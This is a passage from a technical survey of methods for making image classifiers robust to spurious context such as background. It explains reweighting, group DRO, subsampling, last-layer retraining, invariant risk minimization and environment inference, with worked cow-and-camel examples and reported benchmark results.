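where the outer sum runs over values of M and the inner sum over labels y′. In a version of the digit experiment that included such a mediator, Little and Badawy raised accuracy on unconfounded data from 52% to 86%. Photographs rarely come with a recorded variable of this kind.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning*, use the network's own features as the mediator between an image and its label. But an image determines its features, while the front-door formula requires the label's probability given the features of one image and the identity of another. That combination never occurs unless the two images have exactly the same features. Li and colleagues therefore define the probability as the network's prediction for the first image after a training step on the second. This may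 be a good way to train a network, but it doesn't estimate the missing probability from data.

### Substitutes for unseen confounders

Statisticians have debated a more general version of this problem, in which one outcome has many possible causes. Wang and Blei proposed the deconfounder for such studies. A hidden confounder that influences several of the causes makes them correlated. The analyst fits a model to those correlations, uses it to infer a substitute for the confounder, and adjusts for that substitute. The method assumes that no hidden confounder affects only one of the causes. For photographs, the causes might be the objects in a picture and the hidden confounder the type of scene.

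D'Amour (2019), in *Comment*, argues that this assumption is not enough, because the same causes cannot serve both as measurements of the confounder and as the treatments whose effects the analyst wants. If the confounder cannot be recovered exactly from the causes, the data are compatible with many effects. If it can, positivity fails, because each combination of causes occurs with only one value of the confounder.

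The ambiguity in the imperfect case can be very large. Suppose that half of all pictures with a toaster were taken in kitchens, that half of all pictures with a toaster contain a kettle, and that kitchens make up 10% of all pictures. An analyst has inferred these figures correctly without knowing which pictures show kitchens, and wants to know how often a kettle would appear if someone put toasters in scenes at random.

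| Where the pictures with both a toaster and a kettle were taken | P(kettle given do(toaster)) |
|---|---|
| All in kitchens | 10% |
| Half in kitchens | 50% |
| None in kitchens | 90% |

All three cases fit what the analyst knows. More pictures would make the known percentages more precise but would not narrow the range.

Stronger assumptions can produce a single answer. One of Wang and Blei's theorems, for example, assumes that the causes and the confounder do not interact in their effect on the outcome. D'Amour warns that the data cannot fully test such assumptions, and that the usual margins of error leave out this uncertainty. An analyst with enough data could therefore become very confident in a wrong number. D'Amour recommends sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the effect under a range of assumptions about the hidden confounder.

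Some narrower questions can be answered. The analyst can use some causes to measure the confounder and estimate the effects of the others, provided the first group determines the confounder completely and the remaining causes still vary for each of its values. The analyst can also test whether a substitute for the confounder makes the causes independent of one another, as it should if it captures the confounder. D'Amour suggests using such tests to decide whether to estimate an effect at all, although they are difficult to do reliably.

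For the cow pictures, the closest equivalent is to infer the ground from the pixels outside the animal and then weight the pictures as if the ground had been recorded. The inference has to be very accurate. If a scene classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of ground, it will label 36 of the 720 cows on grass as "sand", along with 19 of the 20 cows on sand. Most of the cow pictures that get a large weight for the label "sand" therefore show grass. After weighting, 83% of the cows are still on grass, compared with 97.3% before weighting and 50% with perfect labels.

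## Reweighting and balancing the data

When someone has recorded the ground under each animal, an engineer can correct the dataset by weighting some pictures more than others. Backdoor adjustment gives one choice of weights, 1/p(y | z), but the right choice depends on the pictures the classifier will have to classify.

### The world's proportions or equal groups

The general rule is importance weighting. If a group makes up a share p of the dataset and a share q of the pictures the classifier will be used on, each picture in the group gets a weight of q/p.

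Suppose each pairing of animal and ground will be as common in deployment as it is in the world. People posted typical pairings with probability 0.9 and atypical ones with probability 0.1, so the engineer can undo this selection by weighting the photos by 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, respectively. These inverse selection weights restore the counts of each pairing in the world, whereas balancing makes animal and ground independent.

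| Group | Images | Inverse selection weight | Weighted total | Balancing weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 720 | 1.11 | 800 | 1.03 | 740 |
| Cow on sand | 20 | 10 | 200 | 37 | 740 |
| Camel on grass | 20 | 10 | 200 | 37 | 740 |
| Camel on sand | 720 | 1.11 | 800 | 1.03 | 740 |

Inverse selection weights keep the part of the association between animal and background that climate causes, while balancing removes that part too. The difference matters when the animal is hard to see. Suppose a blurred animal stands on grass and its outline favours camel by 3 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 3 in favour of cow with the world's proportions, but stay at 3 to 1 in favour of camel with balanced groups. "Cow" is the better answer for a fixed camera in the same regions, where most animals on grass are cows. Balancing is better if the classifier will work in places where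 animals and backgrounds may be paired differently, or if a mistake about a cow on sand matters as much as any other.

Engineers almost never know the selection probabilities for web photographs, because they cannot be estimated from the dataset alone. An underestimate corrects only part of the bias. If an engineer assumed that people preferred typical pairings by 3 to 1 when the true figure was 9 to 1, the reweighted data would still have 92.3% of the cows on grass instead of 80%. Fixed cameras could supply the true proportions, but only for the places where they are installed. Balancing needs only the counts in the dataset, which is probably why most methods aim for it.

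### Effective sample size

Large weights make a dataset less informative, because a few pictures then determine much of the result. If three of the 20 cows on sand happen to be calves, balancing makes the dataset behave as though it had 111 calves on sand. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted pictures would give the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

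For the 1,480 pictures, this gives

- inverse selection weights: 2,000² / 5,778 = 692
- balancing weights: 2,960² / 56,281 = 156

Adding more pictures of cows on grass would hardly help, because with only 40 atypical pictures the effective size of the balanced dataset can never exceed 160. Adding another 40 atypical pictures would raise it to about 303. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) proves that a larger effective sample size gives a tighter bound on a weighted model's error.

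### Why weights stop working in large networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with up to 256 times as much weight on one class as on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labelled "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. The same thing happened with a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, and with photographs where 5% of the labels were wrong.

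The logistic loss helps explain why. For a picture with a large margin m, the loss is close to e⁻ᵐ. In the cow dataset, balancing gives an atypical picture 36 times the weight of a typical one, and

36 × e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − 3.58).

The extra weight therefore acts like a reduction of 3.58 in the picture's margin. This is large when margins are around 1, but margins keep growing once a network fits every training picture, and at a margin of 100 the reduction barely matters. The max-margin solution that a linear classifier approaches depends on where the pictures lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, develop a formal theory of the effect.

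Three remedies follow from this. Early stopping ends training while the margins are still small. A strong L2 penalty, which penalizes the squares of the network's internal weights, keeps the margins from growing. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit those weights, and it did not help in Byrd and Lipton's tests. Subsampling instead discards pictures from the larger groups, which can remove the ones that determine where the boundary lies.

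Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of an L2 penalty determines how much the importance weights count, and nobody has a principled way to choose that strength. In practice, researchers try many settings and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out pictures.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Group DRO aims to minimize the highest average loss in any group. A model that achieves this also has the lowest worst-case average loss over all possible mixtures of the groups, so the engineer does not have to choose between real-world and equal group proportions.

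The method needs a group label for every training picture. Each group has a weight q, and training repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the loss on a picture and multiply its group's q by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant.
2. Rescale all the q's so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network on that picture, with a step proportional to its group's q.

With standard settings, group DRO failed on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. Both networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, so no group had a high loss for group DRO to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues then made the L2 penalty 1,000 times stronger on CelebA and 10,000 times stronger on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy with group DRO rose to 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds, but ordinary training with the same penalties scored only 37.8% and 21.3%. A network under a strong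 penalty cannot fit every picture, and with ordinary training it fits the rare groups poorly, which group DRO prevents.

Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by trial. With C = 2, this would add 0.07 to the loss for cows on grass and 0.45 for cows on sand. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell by about 3 points.

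### Discarding pictures until the groups are equal

Subsampling also needs group labels but is simpler. Before training, the engineer randomly discards pictures from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. This would shrink the cow dataset to 80 pictures and Waterbirds from 4,795 to 224.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) gave seven methods the same tuning budget on two image and two text datasets. Subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA. Its average over the four datasets was 78.8%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO, but a pass through the data took 5 minutes instead of 39. It also depended much less on regularization. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, its average fell by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for reweighting.

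Reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling. Suppose a program draws 1,480 cow and camel pictures at random, half of them from the atypical groups. It will draw each atypical picture about 18 times, but only about 40% of the typical ones will be drawn at all. If training stops there, the network has in effect learned from a subsample.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to balance the groups lowers the worst-group error of a max-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. A large group is likely to contain more of these extremes than a small one, and they can shift the decision boundary in the larger group's favour.

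Subsampling does worse when the misleading cue is useful in only a small part of the data. One of the text tasks was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" hint at a contradiction. Only 7% of the examples contained such a word, so equalizing the groups meant discarding 96% of the data. Subsampling scored 68.9% in the worst group, and group DRO scored 78.0%. The good result on Waterbirds was also partly due to earlier training, because the network had already learned from ImageNet and probably needed few bird pictures.

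With the same tuning, ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, so balancing itself added less than 4 points there. The tuning used group labels on the held-out pictures. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, subsampling lost 10.4 points across the four datasets and group DRO lost 14.9.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognize the object. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no atypical pictures. It scored 38.4% in the worst group of the normal test set, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Its features evidently contained enough information to identify the birds, but its last layer, which combines those features into an answer,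 gave too much weight to the background.

Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, therefore leaves most of the network alone. It needs a trained network and a small set of pictures with group labels, preferably pictures that the network has not seen:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way and discard its last layer.
2. Cut the groups in the small set to equal size.
3. Train a new last layer on those pictures, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore unhelpful features.
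4. Repeat with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting layers.

Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about 4 points on each. It takes minutes even for a large network. Retraining also made an ImageNet network more accurate on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

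The method can only use features that the network has learned. When the researchers repeated Shah and colleagues' test with digits stacked above vehicles, they could not accurately recover the vehicle from the network's features if the digit matched the label in every training picture. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

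### When the context is a strip of pixels

Grouping requires contexts that fall into a few categories. If the context is a strip of pixels around the edge of the picture, almost every picture is a group of its own. Nuisance-randomized distillation, or NuRD, can use such a context. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, call the context a nuisance. The method needs it only during training:

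1. Divide the pictures into several parts. For each part, train a model on the others to predict the label from the nuisance alone.
2. Give each picture the weight p(y)/p(y | z), where the model supplies p(y | z). These are the backdoor weights, scaled by how common the label is.
3. Train a classifier on the weighted pictures, with a penalty if its features, together with the label, carry information about the nuisance.

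Dividing the data into parts guards against memorization. A model that had memorized its training pictures would assign a probability of 1 to every correct label, so the weights would do nothing to break the link between label and context.

The penalty discourages the classifier from using features that mix the object and its context. Suppose cows are darker than camels and grass is darker than sand. In balanced data, a dark picture is more likely to show a cow, so a classifier trained on it without the penalty might use overall darkness to identify cows. But if most cows later appear on sand, a dark picture will usually show a camel on grass, because the ground fills more of the frame than the animal does.

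Puli and colleagues tested NuRD on a version of Waterbirds in which 90% of the birds had their usual background in training but only 10% did in the test. They used a 14-pixel border of each image as the nuisance. Accuracy was 66% with ordinary training and 83% with NuRD, compared with 90% for a model trained on data where bird and background were unrelated. On chest X-rays from two sources, NuRD raised accuracy from 37% to 61%. Guessing would score 50%, and the researchers say 61% is too low for clinical use.

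The weights are sensitive to errors in p(y | z), particularly when it is small. If the probability of a cow given a sand background should be 0.027 but the model estimates 0.01, the picture's weight becomes 2.7 times too large. Neural networks tend to be overconfident in this way. A second version of NuRD, which generates new pictures instead of weighting existing ones, did no better than chance on Waterbirds.

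The border is easy to use, but it misses context near the middle of the picture. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) instead corrupts whole images so that they lose information about the object. A model trained on the corrupted images has to predict the label from what remains, and its predictions determine how much weight each training image gets.

### Methods without group labels

Just Train Twice uses a network's own mistakes to guess which pictures are atypical. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe two stages:

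1. Train an ordinary network for a limited time and list the training pictures it gets wrong.
2. Train a second network on all the pictures, with those on the list repeated many times.

If the first network classified cows and camels only by the ground, the list would contain exactly the 40 atypical pictures, and repeating each one 36 times would balance the dataset. On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5% of the worst group's pictures, but they made up only 19.1% of the list. The method still raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% there and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across two image and two text datasets, it closed an average of 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Replacing every listed Waterbirds picture with another from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, which suggests that the method works by changing the groups' proportions.

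The length of the first stage is critical because a network that trains for too long fits every picture, leaving the list empty. Choosing this length requires held-out pictures with group labels, though 119 were enough on Waterbirds. When Liu and colleagues tuned the method for average accuracy, it scored 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, worse than their ordinary networks. The gain may also depend on how well the ordinary network is tuned. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, Just Train Twice averaged 74.1%, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training.

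Later work tries to identify the problem pictures more precisely. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses a model's uncertainty to find where the model relies too heavily on non-causal features, then corrects it without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also searches for hidden groups.

Stable learning does not look for groups at all. It chooses weights that make a network's features independent of one another. If a cow's outline becomes independent of the ground, and the outline determines the label, then the ground no longer predicts the label. For the cow dataset, the result would be the balancing weights. StableNet, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, designed for images, needs only pictures and labels. It alternates between two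 steps:

1. Pass each feature x through several random functions of the form √2 cos(ωx + φ), and find the picture weights that make the covariances between the transformed features as small as possible. The cosines reveal dependence that does not follow a straight line.
2. Train the network on the weighted pictures, which changes the features.

The program also stores features from earlier batches, so the weights reflect more than the few pictures in the current batch. On NICO, the animal pictures with labelled contexts, some contexts were much more common than others in training, and the test used new contexts. Accuracy in this setting rose from 51.7% to 59.8%.

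This approach has a weakness in that the program isn't told which features belong to the object, so it also tries to make a cow's horns independent of its hooves, although that link is harmless. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that such weights can identify the right variables under ideal conditions. But perfect independence is hard to reach with a finite dataset, and *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) points out that making useful features independent of one another shrinks the effective sample size so much that the method needs an enormous dataset. It therefore alternates between discarding some variables and reweighting, so that fewer features have to be independent. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) averages sample weights to reduce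 the variance.

Rare groups remain a problem even when the labels are perfect. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) argues that a few pictures cannot represent the variety within a group, and that each additional spurious cue makes the groups smaller.

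## Training for invariance across environments

Reweighting requires either a record of each picture's context or a guess at it. An engineer who has neither may still know that the pictures came from different environments, meaning subsets of the data in which the link between label and context differs. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of cows photographed in two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. Grass is a more reliable sign of a cow in the second country, but a cow's shape should be equally reliable in both. A relation that holds in every environment is more likely to be causal than one that varies, and so more likely to hold in a new environment.

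Engineers usually discard this evidence by pooling and shuffling their data. The builders of MNIST, the best-known set of handwritten digits, mixed digits collected from different writers under different conditions so that the training and test sets would be alike.

### From causes to features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure. Invariant causal prediction starts with an outcome, a list of variables that might cause it, and data from several environments. It has two steps:

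1. For every possible set of variables, including the empty set, test whether the set predicts the outcome in the same way in all environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
2. Report only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

The set of direct causes should pass the invariance test if the environments do not directly alter the outcome and no hidden variable confounds it. If each test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of reporting no false causes, though it may report no causes at all. With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so the procedure reports nothing.

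An example from Arjovsky and colleagues, with everyday names added, shows how coefficients can vary. Rain makes grass grow, and farmers turn the grass into hay. Rain and the other influences on grass each have a variance of 10 in one region and 20 in another.

| Predictors of grass growth | Coefficients, first region | Coefficients, second region |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 1 |
| Hay | 0.95 | 0.98 |
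| Rain and hay | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data would rely mostly on hay, and its predictions would fail wherever farmers stopped making hay. Only a model that uses rain alone has the same coefficient in both regions. But invariant causal prediction would reject even that model, because its errors are larger in the second region.

The procedure is also impractical for photographs, because the number of sets doubles with each variable and an image has many thousands of pixels. Those pixels are also not causes of the object they show, such as a cow.

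### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to avoid these problems. It learns a representation Φ, such as the features a network computes from an image, together with a classifier w that turns those features into an answer. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, IRM aims to

minimize the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over all training environments,

subject to w minimizing Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄ in every environment.

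The problem has two levels because testing any Φ requires finding the best classifier for it in each environment. For the usual losses, the condition holds if the average label for a given value of the features is the same in all environments. The size of the errors may differ between environments, so rain would meet the condition.

Solving this exactly is very difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. They first considered the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, but this measure behaves badly. As Φ shrinks an unreliable feature towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight, and the penalty jumps just where Φ drops the feature altogether. The slope of the loss has no such jump. And since Φ can absorb any rescaling of the classifier, they could fix w at 1. The practical version, IRMv1, minimizes the sum over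 environments of

Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × [the derivative of Rᵉ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1]².

The penalty is above zero if multiplying all the model's scores by a number slightly different from 1 would lower the loss in some environment. Suppose a model uses only the ground, the two countries supply equal numbers of pictures, and camels are as closely tied to sand as cows are to grass. The ground indicates the right animal in 85% of all pictures, so the model learns log-odds of 1.73. Lower scores would reduce the loss in the first country, where the figure is 80%, and higher scores would reduce it in the second, where it is 90%. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the multiplier are 0.087 and −0.087, and each country adds the square, 0.0075, to the penalty before multiplication by λ. A model that used only the animal's shape, and was right 95% of the time in both countries, would add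 nothing.

To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the rest as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape could predict the label only 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
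|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came within about 6 points of a model given no colour information. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that IRM's settings came from a random search scored partly on the test environment. When they repeated the experiment with a squared loss and random settings, IRM still clearly beat ordinary training in test loss. But nobody has a principled way to choose λ, and choosing the settings from the training environments alone gave a model with a higher test loss than one that always predicted 0, midway between the two labels.

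The coloured digits also suit IRM because the two labels are equally common in every environment. If cows make up half the animals in one country and 80% in another, a cow-shaped animal has a 95% chance of being a cow in the first and a 98.7% chance in the second. The relation between shape and label then varies too, and IRM will penalize using shape. Balancing the classes within each country first would remove this particular difference.

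The IRM paper closes with a dialogue between two fictional students, one of whom doubts that labelled photographs need the method. The student argues that if annotators everywhere give the same picture the same label, the relation between image and label is already invariant, and ordinary training should find it with enough data and a large enough network. The student concedes that this argument fails when data are scarce, as photographs of cows on sand usually are.

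### Matching predictions across contexts

If someone has recorded the context, a penalty can target it directly, even with data from only one environment. Veitch and colleagues built two such penalties from the signatures of counterfactual invariance. Both use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. For a context Z with two values, the marginal penalty is

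MMD[P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1)],

and the conditional penalty is the sum, over labels y, of

MMD[P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = y), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = y)].

The marginal penalty pushes a model to predict cows and camels in the same proportions on grass as on sand. The conditional penalty, which suits photographs, compares cows on grass with cows on sand, and camels on grass with camels on sand. The program calculates the chosen penalty on each training batch and adds it to the loss. In the cow dataset, a random batch of 64 pictures would contain fewer than one cow on sand on average, so an engineer would have to sample the rare groups more often.

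Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on text, where they could change an example's context and leave the rest alone. In one experiment, a language model predicted the scores of clothing reviews. The words "the" and "a" carried a random mark correlated with the score, and the test switched the mark. At best, this changed 1.4% of predictions with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty. Making the marginal penalty strong enough to give stable predictions greatly reduced accuracy.

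They then used natural reviews, with the star rating as a stand-in for tone, and swapped positive and negative adjectives. One task was to predict "helpful" votes, which the text influences. The other was to predict whether the product had a "clothing" tag, which reflects the kind of product and so influences the text. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps in both tasks. In the second task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive than they were with no penalty.

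Choosing the right penalty also improved accuracy when the link between tone and label changed. On the sentence pairs where "never" suggests a contradiction, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same answer, and its worst-group accuracy was zero.

An environment differs from a context feature. If reviews come from several websites, a model should not change its answer because of an irrelevant change in tone, but reviews on one site may really be better than those on another. Veitch and colleagues show that if the environment affects only a common cause of label and context, then the features that context does not influence are independent of the environment given the label. The conditional penalty can then take the same form with environments in place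 of contexts, though for a different reason.

### When context looks invariant

Two environments can be enough to expose one unreliable feature, but photographs have many such features. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which the label determines both invariant features, whose link with the label is fixed, and environmental features, whose link varies between environments. They proved that, for linear models, the solution to IRM excludes the environmental features only if there are more environments than environmental features.

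With fewer environments, several unreliable features can combine into one that looks reliable. For example, suppose grass and fences each have a score, both scores have the same spread everywhere, and the average scores for camels are the opposite of those for cows.

| Average score for cows | Grass | Fence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second country | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New country | −1 | −1 | −2 |

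Neither grass nor fences alone predicts cows equally well in the first two countries, but their sum does. The sum satisfies the IRM condition and lowers the loss, so IRM will use it, and the model will do badly in the new country. Training on a suitable third country would show that the sum's predictive power also varies. But with a thousand such context features, IRM would need more than a thousand environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor based only on environmental features can satisfy the condition and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee for linear models overestimates the number of environments needed, and note that two were often enough in their experiments.

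For nonlinear models, adding training environments may not help unless they cover nearly every kind of environment in which the model will be used. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features for inputs close to the training environments and all the features elsewhere. During training it is almost indistinguishable from the ideal predictor, and its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. In an environment far from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and if the correlations reverse there, it can be wrong almost every time. They prove that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it.

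Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which arises even with one context feature and unlimited data. In their simplified version of the coloured digits, labels are +1 or −1 and shape matches the label 90% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Prediction if shape and colour both indicate +1 | Prediction if only shape indicates +1 | Test loss |
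|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the practical penalty at full strength | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The practical penalty makes the model depend more on colour than ordinary training does. The penalty measures only whether rescaling all the predictions together would help. In both training environments, the third model is overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree. These errors cancel, so the penalty is zero. Adding more environments would not help if colour matched the label more than 72% of the time in each of them. With real networks and digit images in these proportions, IRM did about as well as ordinary training.

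The condition is also fragile when data are limited. In another of their examples, shape predicts the wrong label exactly 25% of the time in each of three environments, and IRM finds the invariant predictor. If sampling changes these figures to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes for colour, the only model left under the practical penalty at full strength is one that always predicts 0. A moderate penalty avoids this but makes the choice of λ matter even more.

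### Later variants

Many researchers have revised the method. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) used ideas from game theory, and other early versions penalized differences in loss between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues extended their negative results to several of these early versions. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* addresses the original guarantee's restriction to linear models. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) handles environments that arrive one after another.

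In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) attribute much of IRM's weakness in large networks to overfitting. As with group DRO, once a network fits every training picture, little training error remains for the method to use. They cite attempts to counter this by restricting the network to fewer connections or reweighting the examples.

Qin and colleagues added a weighting term to existing invariance methods and report consistent gains. The weights are meant to balance unreliable features against reliable ones, so the term combines invariance with the kind of adjustment that needs no environments. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) adapts IRM to data without labels. These variants let researchers use invariance training in more settings, but they still need environments that differ in the right way.

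### What could serve as an environment

Web photographs do not arrive sorted into environments, though many come with a date, a place or a camera model. Lin and colleagues derive two conditions for using such information Z to split a dataset:

- Once the invariant features are known, Z adds nothing about the label.
- For every unreliable feature, some split based on Z changes its link with the label.

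They prove that, under their other assumptions, both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for their method to work. The method discards a useful feature if the first condition fails and keeps an unreliable one if the second fails. Based on a causal graph, they suggest the time, coordinates and temperature of a photograph as candidates. Kamath and colleagues suggest comparing Ireland, where most cow pictures show grass, with India, where many more show city streets. The two conditions suggest different strengths and risks for the kinds of information that web photographs commonly carry.

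| Possible environment | Why context might vary | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Climate, farming and customs differ | Breeds and the number of cows differ too |
| Uploader | People have different habits | Most supply few pictures, often of one kind of animal |
| Camera | Lenses affect distance and framing | People choose lenses to suit the animal |
| Website or source dataset | Each selects pictures differently | The animal may determine where a picture ends up, and labelling standards differ |

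The last row conflicts with Peters and colleagues' rule that analysts may split data only by a variable that is not an effect of the outcome. For example, a farming website may take most of the clear pictures of cows and leave the ambiguous ones to other sites. A cow-like shape would then be a more reliable sign of a cow on the farming website, and IRM would penalize a useful feature. Country and camera are safer because both are settled before anyone takes the picture.

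A habit that photographers share everywhere is harder to detect. Suppose people in the two countries, where 80% and 90% of cows are on grass, post typical pairings nine times as readily as atypical ones. The posted pictures then show 97.3% and 98.8% of cows on grass. The gap between the countries shrinks from 10 points to 1.5, and the IRM penalty for a model that uses only the ground falls to about a ninth of what it was. The model's reliance on the ground is still detectable only because the actual shares differ between the countries.

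If photographers have the same habit in every environment, no way of splitting the data will reveal it. Suppose they photograph cows from the side and camels from the front, whatever the country, website or camera. Viewpoint would then predict the animal equally well in all environments and would pass any test of invariance. When all the environments are alike, invariant causal prediction reports no causes, but IRM still returns the model that ordinary training would produce.

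### Inferring the environments

When no suitable record exists, a program can try to construct environments from the pictures and labels. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method called EIIL:

1. Train an ordinary model, which will probably rely on context.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the examples into two environments so that its IRM penalty is as large as possible.
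3. Train a new model on those environments with IRM or group DRO.

If the first model uses only the ground, the ideal split separates the typical cow and camel pictures from the atypical ones. The ground then always predicts the animal correctly in one environment and incorrectly in the other, a much stronger contrast than any two countries would give. On Waterbirds, EIIL improved worst-group accuracy by 18% over ordinary training. On the coloured digits, it did better than IRM did with the original environments. Wang and colleagues' CaaM also applies the IRM penalty to inferred splits. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) presents a method that infers environments and trains the invariant model jointly. It also describes an earlier method, HRM, that finds environments by clustering.

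All these methods need some assumption about which features are unreliable, because the data cannot show this. Lin and colleagues prove it with two processes that produce identical pooled data. In the first, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second, colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The feature to keep is therefore shape in the first process and colour in the second. But in the pooled data from either process, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, and each combination of shape, colour and label is as common in one dataset as in the other.

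They built both datasets from handwritten digits and reversed the unreliable feature in each test.

| Method | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL treats whatever the first model relies on as unreliable. The first model relied on colour in both cases, so EIIL discarded colour both times, which was correct only once. With photographs, it could likewise teach a model to ignore a cow's shape if the first model relied on it. Lin and colleagues prove that the ambiguity exists for any such dataset.

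Their own method, ZIN, limits the possible splits by assigning pictures to environments using only side information, Z. It learns the split that most increases the penalty, while the main model learns to reduce that penalty. They tested it on celebrity portraits in which smiling was correlated with gender, using annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses" as side information. Worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with ordinary training, 50.5% with EIIL and 67.3% with ZIN using seven annotations. With only one annotation, ZIN did no better than ordinary training. IRM with environments based on the gender labels reached 75.0%.

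Location also helped in a task where a model had to identify the type of land cover in Africa from satellite measurements after training on other continents. Accuracy rose from 58.3% with ordinary training to 66.1% when ZIN used latitude and longitude, but only to 62.5% when it used climate records. Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the first condition, because climate itself helps predict land cover. EIIL, which used no side information, scored 64.8%.

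## Collecting or generating images so that context varies

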